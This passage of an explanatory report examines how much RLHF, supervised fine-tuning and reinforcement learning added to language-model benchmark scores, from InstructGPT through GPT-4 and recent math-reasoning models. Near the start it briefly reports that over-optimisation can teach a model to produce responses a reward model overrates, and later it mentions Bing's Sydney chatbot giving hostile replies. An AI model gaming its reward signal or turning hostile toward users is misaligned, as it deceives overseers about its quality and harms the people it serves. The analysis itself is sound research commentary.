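where r₁ is the score of the response that the contractor preferred, r₂ is the score of the other, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the capability index. The gap between two scores is therefore the log-odds that a contractor will prefer the first response. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model responds to a new prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the fine-tuned model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody has to rate these responses, so the process can run for a long time on the contractors' earlier judgements.

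The reward model only approximates those judgements. When the researchers tested reward models on contractors whose rankings had played no part in training, the models picked the preferred response about 70% of the time. If PPO pushes too hard for a high score, the language model may learn to write responses that the reward model overrates. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model that they started with:

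reward = r(x, y) − β × ln( P_new(y | x) / P_start(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and the two P's are the probabilities that the new model and the starting model give to that response. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a response is 200 words long, and the new model is twice as likely as the starting model to produce each word. The logarithm is 200 × ln 2, or about 139. If β is 0.02, the penalty is 2.8, so training favors the change only if it raises the reward model's score by more than that. A gap of 2.8 corresponds to a 94% chance that a contractor would prefer the new response. Ouyang and colleagues got the best human ratings with β between about 0.01 and 0.02, and poor ones with no penalty or with a β of 2.

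Human-feedback training took much less computation than the original training. For the largest model, the reinforcement-learning stage took 1.6% of the computation that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

### Large gains in preference, mixed results on benchmarks

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to make it follow instructions, so a good prompt closed part of the gap. The prompt came from a contest in which two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best wording. Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with the model that had only supervised fine-tuning. The contractors preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time, so reinforcement learning had evidently added something that the demonstrations hadn't.

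These judges came from the group that had supplied the training data, so they might have favoured InstructGPT. But contractors who had supplied none of it had similar preferences, and the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The judges even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

Benchmark scores changed much less, and some fell. The table compares four versions of the full-size model, all with solved examples in the prompt. "RLHF alone" is the method described above. OpenAI also mixed in some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training for the version it called InstructGPT.

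| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (story endings) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (does one statement follow from another?) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

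RLHF alone lowered the model's scores by 18 points on SQuAD and 13 on translation. Researchers call such losses an "alignment tax". Mixing text prediction into the training recovered most of them, and InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag and RTE. Without solved examples in the prompt, however, InstructGPT scored only 15.2 on DROP, compared with GPT-3's 27.5. Almost all of that loss came from supervised fine-tuning, which had already lowered the score to 15.8.

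TruthfulQA shows a clearer benefit from reinforcement learning. With a simple question-and-answer prompt, GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 25% of the time, the supervised model 27% and InstructGPT 69%. The gain was much smaller when the prompt also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. The three scores were then 24%, 21% and 32%.

Human preferences and benchmark scores can change by such different amounts because they cover different tasks. Ouyang and colleagues estimate that classification and question answering, which are common in benchmarks, made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A model could improve greatly at writing and brainstorming without raising any of the curves that people use to track progress.

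### The model missing from the usual chart

A chart of famous models usually goes from GPT-3 to ChatGPT to GPT-4. It leaves out code-davinci-002, a base model that OpenAI had trained on a mixture of text and computer code. This was a new model rather than a further-trained GPT-3, and OpenAI built its GPT-3.5 series on it. Zheng and colleagues tested it along with the models before and after it:

| Model | Starting point | Further training | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval, one attempt |
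|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (GPT-3) | – | None | 34.3% | 12.1% | 0.0% |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Supervised | 46.7% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| code-davinci-002 | New base model | None | 69.1% | 60.2% | 24.2% |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | Supervised | 62.1% | 47.3% | 29.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | RLHF | 63.7% | 59.4% | 57.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | text-davinci-003 | Adapted for chat | 66.6% | 78.2% | 53.9% |
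| GPT-4, March 2023 | New base model | RLHF | 83.7% | 92.1% | 66.3% |

On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, GPT-3 scored 12.1% and code-davinci-002 scored 60.2% without any RLHF. The RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 scored 59.4%, so it didn't set a record. Leaving code-davinci-002 off the chart could make the gain look like the result of RLHF, because that is the best-known difference between GPT-3 and text-davinci-003.

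The same is true of MMLU. In a second set of MMLU scores, again with five examples in the prompt, Zheng and colleagues report 68.3% for the base model, 63.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 65.4% after RLHF. The losses are a little smaller than in the main results, but the three models rank in the same order.

How much RLHF added also depends on the baseline. On GSM8K, supervised fine-tuning of the base model, code-davinci-002, produced text-davinci-002 and lowered the score by 13 points. RLHF then added 12 points to text-davinci-002's score, so the further training as a whole gained nothing over code-davinci-002.

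Zheng and colleagues found that the RLHF model, text-davinci-003, scored lower than the base model, code-davinci-002, on 13 of the 23 benchmarks where a higher score is better, and higher on the other ten. They conclude that the RLHF model was similar to the base model or slightly worse on most benchmarks, except for coding. But some of its gains outside coding were large, such as a rise from 10.7 to 56.4 on DROP and from 7.9% to 33.7% on a multilingual version of GSM8K.

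Much of the DROP gain probably comes from answer format. The original GPT-3 scored 36.5 in OpenAI's own tests, so 10.7 is implausibly low for a much stronger base model. The free-text scoring in the later tests penalises base models that don't keep to the expected form. Because this bias works against base models, the base model's lead on MMLU is more convincing.

The answer format also inflates the apparent benefit of supervised fine-tuning for GPT-3. The table shows a gain of 12 points on MMLU, from 34.3% to 46.7%. But GPT-3 scored 43.9% in the benchmark's original tests, which didn't require it to write out an answer. Compared with that score, the gain is about three points.

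If RLHF didn't cause the jump at code-davinci-002, something about the new base model did. Zheng and colleagues suggest that training on code improved its reasoning. That is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because OpenAI may also have changed the amount and quality of the text and the training method.

### Getting it right first time

HumanEval, the set of programming problems, is the benchmark on which RLHF seems to have helped most. With one attempt per problem, the score nearly doubled from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. With more attempts, the gap shrank and then almost vanished:

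| Attempts per problem | Base model (code-davinci-002) | Supervised (text-davinci-002) | RLHF (text-davinci-003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.2% | 29.3% | 57.6% |
| 10 | 68.9% | 71.9% | 81.3% |
| 100 | 91.5% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

For example, a model that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100. Training that raises its success rate to 60% adds 55 points to its expected one-attempt score on that problem, but less than one point to its 100-attempt score.

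Zheng and colleagues therefore interpret RLHF as making models more reliable at problems they could already solve. They also see a small alignment tax in the 100-attempt scores, but the drop from 91.5% to 89.6% is only three of the benchmark's 164 problems and could easily be due to chance.

Reliability is still valuable. Programmers can benefit from 100 attempts only if they have a way to find the one that works, such as a set of tests. Someone who asks for a single program gets much more use from text-davinci-003.

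Part of the gain may come from the researchers' choice to generate the programs at a temperature of 0.8, which makes a model's choice of words fairly random. Zheng and colleagues found that high temperatures lower one-attempt scores and tend to hurt base models in particular. A lower temperature alone might have narrowed the 33-point gap between the base model and the RLHF model.

### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

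OpenAI compared GPT-4's base model with the RLHF model on multiple-choice questions from exams designed for people. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam abilities came mainly from its original training and that RLHF hadn't significantly affected them.

Scores on some individual exams changed more than the average, in both directions. RLHF raised the score from 67.0% to 72.0% on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and from 57.5% to 67.5% on the quantitative part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. On SAT Math, for university applicants, the score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. Exam sections are short, so some of these changes may be noise. The two GRE scores are consistent with a section of 40 questions, on which ten percentage points is four answers.

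The prompts included solved questions with explanations, which showed the base model what kind of answer to give. The comparison is therefore a good test of what the base model could do with such examples, but not of how well it would have answered someone who just typed in a question.

The two versions can also be compared on standard benchmarks, using OpenAI's scores for the base model and Zheng and colleagues' scores for the version released in March 2023. In each row, both teams gave the model the same number of solved examples.

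| Benchmark | Base GPT-4, OpenAI's tests | Released GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4% | 83.7% |
| HellaSwag | 95.3% | 92.5% |
| ARC Challenge | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| DROP | 80.9 | 78.9 |
| GSM8K, written working | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| HumanEval, one attempt | 67.0% | 66.3% |

The base model is ahead on all six, by at most three points. Differences in prompts or scoring could account for gaps this small, so the table is poor evidence that RLHF made GPT-4 worse. It is better evidence that RLHF didn't produce GPT-4's high scores, since the base model did as well as the released one even on HumanEval, where RLHF had seemed to help GPT-3.5 so much.

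TruthfulQA was again an exception. OpenAI reports that GPT-4's base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and that RLHF then brought a large improvement. OpenAI hadn't checked whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so a leak could explain some of the gain.

RLHF also made GPT-4's confidence less informative. On a sample of MMLU questions, the base model was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. After the further training, its probabilities matched the results much less closely. Accuracy scores don't measure this, because a model can choose the same answers with different levels of confidence.

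### What else OpenAI may have changed

In the table of OpenAI's models, the training labeled "supervised" includes some human feedback. Zheng and colleagues explain that OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on responses that people had written and on model responses that people had rated seven out of seven. Some researchers would call training on the top-rated responses a simple form of reinforcement learning. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 therefore measures the effect of a reward model and PPO, and may leave out part of what human feedback contributed. A broader definition of RLHF wouldn't change the conclusion for MMLU or GSM8K, because text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both scored below the base model on those benchmarks.

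text-davinci-003 may also have been trained on newer or better examples than text-davinci-002, because OpenAI generally used the best data it had when it trained each model. If these examples included more programming problems, some of the HumanEval gain came from the data rather than the method. OpenAI might also have continued the base model's training between the two releases.

Less is known about GPT-4 because OpenAI withheld its size, training data and amount of computation, citing competition and safety. OpenAI did disclose that GPT-4's original training included part of GSM8K's training set, which is separate from the test questions. The base model and the RLHF model were both trained on this data, so it doesn't distort a comparison between them. But it probably accounts for some of GPT-4's 80-point lead over GPT-3 on that benchmark, and that part of the lead didn't come from human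 feedback.

### Ease of use and investment

Someone could accept these results and still argue that RLHF mattered a great deal, because it let people use abilities that had previously required careful prompting. In one example, Ouyang and colleagues asked both models about a piece of code. InstructGPT explained it in plain words, though not quite correctly, while GPT-3 produced a list of multiple-choice options. GPT-3 answered the question on about half of its attempts.

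Benchmark results only partly support this argument. On HellaSwag, adding ten solved examples raised the base model, code-davinci-002, from 39.2% to 73.4%, but raised the supervised fine-tuned model, text-davinci-002, only from 53.3% to 66.4%. Supervised fine-tuning had therefore made the examples less necessary. But the RLHF model, text-davinci-003, scored only 40.1% without examples, about the same as the base model. On ARC Challenge, the base model beat both other models even without examples.

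Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, doubted that it had made much commercial difference. He argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. A commenter found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success, calling RLHF "approximately the only difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of investment in AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of that effect.

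Christiano replied that models had become significantly more capable between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and that the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 was modest. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could use its chat format and because the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved since 2020. The scores for code-davinci-002 support his first point. GPT-3 and ChatGPT differed in much more than RLHF.

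The comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* don't settle whether ChatGPT would have succeeded without RLHF. One critic argued that RLHF gives developers finer control over things like whether a chatbot makes offensive remarks, which the critic considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought their biggest problem was that the underlying models were much weaker. Other commenters disagreed about whether the free, convenient interface was enough to explain the excitement. One had tested text-davinci-002 in conversation several times without being impressed, but found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out.

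Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, seemed to offer a test in early 2023, when it became notorious for hostile replies. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The critic took this as a sign that supervised training alone couldn't produce a commercially viable chatbot. One reply was that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that even text-davinci-002 didn't. Neither side could prove much from one chatbot and a guess about its training. Another commenter pointed out that a company can't learn much from accuracy on ordinary questions about what will happen when thousands of people try to make its chatbot misbehave.

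Christiano and the critic disagreed less about money than it first seemed. The critic had in mind total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, of which $10 billion is 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably agree to that. He guessed that without ChatGPT's release, highly capable AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic guessed closer to eight to sixteen weeks. Both guesses are for ChatGPT as a whole, so the share due to RLHF would be smaller.

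This effect, whatever its size, came too late to explain GPT-4's scores, because OpenAI finished training the base model in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. Money that ChatGPT attracted could have paid for larger or better base models only after its release. If it did, RLHF contributed indirectly to later rises in the curves, and testing those models before and after their own RLHF would not detect that contribution.

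## How can one technique's contribution be separated from the rest?

How much a technique adds to a score can depend on what else developers have changed. Suppose that a new training method raises a small model from 40% to 45% on a benchmark, and a larger model from 60% to 80%:

| | Old method | New method | Gain from the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| Large model | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
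| Gain from size | 20 points | 35 points | |

The two changes together add 40 points. Size alone adds 20 and the method alone adds 5, so the other 15 appear only when a developer makes both changes, an effect statisticians call an interaction. On a best-so-far curve, the gain from whichever change came second includes those 15 points. If developers scale up first, the curve rises by 20 points and then by another 20 when they adopt the method. If they adopt the method first, it rises by 5 and then by 35.

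Averaging over the two orders, method first and size first, credits the method with (5 + 20)/2 = 12.5 of the 40 points and size with 27.5. This average, known as the Shapley value, splits the interaction equally between the two. It divides credit but doesn't predict the change in score any developer would see. Adding the method to the small model raises the score by 5 points, and removing it from the large one lowers the score by 20. An even larger model might gain 30 points from the method, or none.

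Calculating the average also requires a score for every combination of changes, which means four models for two changes and 1,024 for ten. Researchers therefore usually run ablations, experiments that add or remove one ingredient and hold the rest fixed. In the example, removing each ingredient in turn from the final model lowers its score by 20 points for the method and 35 for size. These drops total 55 points, more than the whole gain, while the gains from adding each ingredient separately to the original model total only 25.

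### Models published at each stage of training

Some developers of open models publish a version after each stage of training, which lets outsiders test the stages separately. The Allen Institute for AI does this with its Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models. The models go through supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferences between responses, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which a program rewards answers that pass an automatic check, such as matching the known solution to a math problem.

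Such releases show what the last stage added to a model that had already been through the others. To find out what that stage would add on its own, researchers also need a model that went through it but skipped the earlier stages.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested more than 30 open models on mathematics. Four of these models nearly fill the four cells of the table above. All four go back to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model from Alibaba with 1.5 billion parameters. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

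| Model | Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | None | 11.3% | 5.7% | 51.7% |
| Oat-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 6.7% | 73.5% |
| R1-Distill | Supervised fine-tuning | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| DeepScaleR | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |

On MATH-500, reinforcement learning added 21.8 points when applied to the base model but only 2.9 when applied after supervised fine-tuning. On AIME 2024, it added less to the base model (4.7 points) than after fine-tuning (8.3 points). Part of this pattern comes from measuring gains in points. In log-odds, the AIME 2024 gains are almost equal, at 0.40 and 0.38, while the MATH-500 gains still differ, at 0.95 and 0.25. Supervised fine-tuning had apparently already taught the model much of what reinforcement learning would have taught it about MATH-500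 problems.

The comparison is imperfect because Oat-Zero and DeepScaleR come from different teams with different methods and data. Hochlehnert and colleagues also let DeepScaleR write up to 32,768 tokens (pieces of words) per answer but limited Oat-Zero to 4,096. Luck may also have helped DeepScaleR, since it had the best AIME scores of nine models that developers had built from R1-Distill with reinforcement learning.

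R1-Distill's 33-point gain on MATH-500 is also hard to credit to a single technique. DeepSeek fine-tuned it on solutions written by a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The gain came during supervised fine-tuning, but the solutions might not have existed without reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on another model's solutions also had different effects when models got several attempts per problem. In a separate comparison on AIME 2024, DeepScaleR, which was trained with reinforcement learning, beat R1-Distill by 9.0 points with one attempt, 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. RLHF had shown the same pattern on HumanEval, making OpenAI's model more reliable at problems it could already solve. But s1.1-7B, which was fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, beat its starting model by 5.7 points with one attempt and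 13.5 with ten, so it had probably learned to solve new problems. The lead from reinforcement learning doesn't always disappear with more attempts, since DeepScaleR was still 2.2 points ahead with ten attempts on AIME 2025.

### Gains that shrink against a better baseline

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to generate answers, scores varied by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different hardware changed its score by up to eight points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

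Several published gains disappeared under that rule. Applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill had reportedly produced gains of 10% to 15% in the three Open-RS models. In the retest, they averaged between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, not significantly better than R1-Distill's 28.7%. Of the nine models that started from R1-Distill, only DeepScaleR made clear gains across benchmarks. Two of the other eight were meant to give shorter answers, so their flat scores don't mean they failed.

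Reinforcement learning did better when it started from a base model. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% on MATH-500 to between 76.5% and 79.4%, depending on the project. But Alibaba's instruction-following version of the model scored 82.9%, and Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning was still generally superior. That conclusion is less secure than the scores, because Alibaba used both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make its version. One exception was Open Reasoner Zero, trained by reinforcement learning from a general Qwen2.5 base model, which beat Alibaba's version on five of six benchmarks.

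Poor testing of the starting model can inflate a gain even more than luck. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a LessWrong post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning. In most of them, the scores reported for the starting models were well below those from Alibaba or from standardised tests. They reported that some models did worse after reinforcement learning than the starting model did when tested properly. Better prompts, recommended sampling settings and more careful reading of the answers could raise scores as much as the training had. Prabhu also worked on the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, so the two critiques aren't fully independent.

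Some of the higher baseline scores came from prompts with solved examples, while the papers' trained models were tested without any. Chandak and colleagues concede that this isn't entirely fair, but argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt. That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether the training was worthwhile. Measuring what the training changed requires testing the starting model and the trained model with the same prompt, one that the starting model can handle.

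A baseline score can be unreliable even when both models are tested under the same protocol. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), a study of whether gains from reinforcement learning carry over to other subjects, one model scored 8.0% on MATH-500 before training and 77.4% after. But before training it also scored 40.5% on AMC competition problems, on which models usually do worse than on MATH-500. The 8.0% probably reflects trouble with the answer format, at least in part. Format problems can also make training look harmful. Another model in the study fell from 26.6% to 2.5% on a multiple-choice medical exam, far below what guessing would give, probably because it had stopped giving answers in a form the scoring program could read.

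### Random rewards as a placebo

One way to isolate a technique's contribution is to compare it with a placebo, as drug trials do. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of comparison for reinforcement learning. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers in one case and randomly picked answers in the other. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards and by 21.4 with random ones. On this model and benchmark, only 7.7 points of the gain depended on the reward carrying information about which answers were right.

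Even the placebo gain depends on the baseline. The model started at 49.4% in these experiments, but at 64.3% in the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Measured from the higher score, the gains would be 14.2 points with correct rewards and 6.5 with random ones. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this difference to the chat template, the standard text that software wraps around a user's question. The base model had never been trained with the template and did much worse with it. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from adapting to the template.

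Some effect of random rewards remained after this correction, and researchers disagree about its cause. Wu and colleagues attribute it to leaked test questions. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It also answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems published after Qwen2.5 came out, the Qwen model's completion rate dropped to zero.

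The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, and repeated the training. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. These results are good evidence that correct rewards can teach a model something, but weaker evidence that leaks caused the earlier gains from random rewards. The new problems are long calculations, which may not benefit from the habits that help on competition problems.

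The leak also complicates a finding by Hochlehnert and colleagues that some gains on AIME 2024 from reinforcement learning didn't carry over to AIME 2025. They suspected that the training had overfitted the models to older problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, however, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest for a fifth of the AIME 2024 problems and none of the AIME 2025 ones. Models built on Qwen2.5 may therefore have had an advantage on the older test before any reinforcement learning.

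Shao and colleagues' explanation involves GRPO, the training algorithm they used. For each problem, the model writes several answers, and GRPO makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If the rewards are random, these changes should cancel out. But GRPO also limits how far a word's probability can move in one round. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction and a word has a probability of 90%. GRPO stops lowering the probability at 72%, but the probability can never reach the upper limit of 108%, because it can't exceed 100%. The limit therefore blocks some decreases but no increases, so the word becomes more likely on average.

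The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* argues that this bias strengthens whatever the model already tended to do. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, tends to write code as part of its reasoning. Lambert, who worked on the study, reports in the Interconnects commentary *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that this habit rose from about 65% of answers to more than 90% with uninformative rewards, and that accuracy rose too. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a much simpler setting, a choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards the option that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older algorithm without the limit, did not.

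Later papers continue both lines of explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's outputs are. It also argues that the problems it used for training don't appear among the sources Alibaba lists for Qwen2.5-Math, though the test problems could still have leaked. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers of the network that retrieve memorised answers. However, it treats every question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what it sets out to show. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links such surprising results to how well a model already suits the task.

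The explanations are compatible, since recalling a memorised solution may be one of the habits GRPO strengthens. Either way, the random-reward gain drew on something the base model already had. Without a placebo, someone comparing scores before and after training would have credited all 29 points to learning from correct answers.

### Separating better methods from more computation

Across the whole industry, developers have increased computation and improved their methods in the same years. If both rise together, a regression of scores on date and computation can't reliably tell them apart. Ho and colleagues got around this by using families of models in which the developer kept the same data and methods and varied the size. They assumed that

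capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

where capability is a model's score on their index, k is the benefit of more computation, and b stands for everything else. Within a family b is constant, so comparing the small and large models gives k. The researchers had enough data for three of Meta's families, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. Ten times the computation therefore adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units of capability.

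With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model whose training computation they knew. Among leading models it rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The answer depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in computation needed | 95% interval |
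|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

When k is low, extra computation explains less of the progress and better methods explain more. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but kept it because they had no strong reason to leave it out, so the overall range is 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean no improvement in efficiency.

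In the same study, the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year in total. If better methods added 0.3 of that, they account for slightly more than half. But Ho and colleagues put the plausible range for methods at 0.1 to 0.5 units, or from under a fifth to about nine-tenths of the total. The methods term, b, covers data, network design and every later stage of training, so this approach can't isolate RLHF or any other single technique.

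The factor of six is an example of a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs five times as much computation as a new one to achieve the same result, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 5. The measure is useful because it expresses the gains from very different techniques in the same unit. But multiplying the gains of several techniques can mislead, because techniques interact. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested improvements to language models one at a time, and the separate gains multiplied to 21.7. When they combined the improvements, the actual gain was 7.9. This negative interaction is the opposite of the one in the example with size and a new method.

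The gain from a technique can also depend on how much computation the developer has. Gundlach and colleagues compared the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, with the Transformer, the type that GPT-3 and its successors use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. If the trend holds at the amounts of computation that developers used in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, the factor would be about 77.

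This matters for estimates of past progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an earlier study led by Ho, had put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) also considered whether new methods had changed how steeply performance rises with scale, and judged the effect negligible. Gundlach and colleagues disagree. They reconstruct a gain of about 3,360-fold at 2023 levels of computation:

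- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with Transformers
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and amount of training text
- 2.6-fold from all the other changes they included.

With very little computation, the total would be only about 20-fold.

These totals are extrapolations. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's size, and a small error in the slope would become a large one when extrapolated that far. Gundlach and colleagues might also have found better settings for the LSTM if they had searched longer. They did not test data selection or reinforcement learning.

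If they are right that gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. In their example, a series of ever-larger models all use the same modern design. The compute-equivalent gain grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers, so its growth rate is zero. GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so a comparison that uses it as the baseline should not count the switch from LSTMs, which accounts for most of the reconstructed gain.

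*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses two simple formulas to explain how analysts can credit better methods for gains that came from more computation. Analysts often assume that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training computation, and calculate A by dividing capability by T. Suppose the true formula is min(A, T) × T, so that better methods help only when there is enough computation to exploit them. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Doubling T raises it to 20 × 20 = 400. An analyst who divides by T gets 10 before and 20 after, and concludes that the methods have become twice as good, although A never changed.

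The paper accepts that past improvements worked best at large scale, but suggests this may be because developers were scaling up and looked for methods that suited larger models. If so, researchers in a world with less computation might have found more improvements for small models, and the historical pattern is a poor guide to what they could achieve.

### Giving every model the same preparation

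Newer base models may also score higher because their developers prepared them for the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from training on leaked test questions. A developer may add multiple-choice exercises to the training data, or choose the data that gives the best benchmark scores, without using any test questions. Both practices are legitimate, but a model trained on multiple-choice exercises has an advantage over one that wasn't.

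The researchers tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split them into older and newer groups at November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. With the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics exercises for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, which narrowed the gap between the groups to about half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero. On MMLU, the gap stayed that small when the researchers gave only the newer models their best fine-tuning settings.

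Two further experiments support their explanation. Fine-tuned copies of the older models scored an estimated 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 higher on GSM8K, close to the newer models' actual leads. The researchers also changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. When they judged each model by how likely it found each answer, newer models had no real lead. When the prompt listed the answers and the model had to pick a letter, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. The questions were the same both times, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the lead. Newer models were mainly better at the multiple-choice format.

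Some of the lead remained on harder benchmarks. It shrank from 3.6 points to 2.4 on MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU with ten choices per question, and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest MATH problems. Both remaining leads are statistically significant. The preparation may have suited these tests less well, since most of the practice questions had four choices. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four choices, the remaining lead was 1.6 points and no longer significant.

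The newer models' extra ability may still be real. A person who works through 600,000 mathematics exercises learns mathematics as well as the format of the test, and the same may be true of a model. A newer model that learned these skills in its original training is also more useful to someone who doesn't plan to fine-tune it. But the result shows that the older models could catch up with comparatively little extra training, so their low scores were a poor measure of what they could learn to do.

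Comparing scores at equal training computation can also miss progress in getting the same performance from smaller models. Many newer models are small because small models are cheaper to run, and they are trained on far more text than would make the most efficient use of training computation. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which took similar computation to train but is almost nine times as large.

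These results are a reason for caution about the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues used ordinary benchmark scores, so some of the rise in b may come from developers preparing their models for the kinds of task in the tests. How much is unknown, because nobody has given all the models in their index the same preparation. The study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also covers models only up to mid-2024, before reasoning models came to hold the top scores.

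## Why have the curves risen faster since 2024?

Language-model scores began to rise faster in 2024, the year OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models differ from earlier ones in how they are trained, how much reasoning they write out, and how much computation they use per answer. All three changes arrived within months of one another, so the curves are better evidence that progress sped up than of what caused it.

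### Measuring models by the length of their tasks

Much of the evidence comes from METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to each model's results. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, write the curve as

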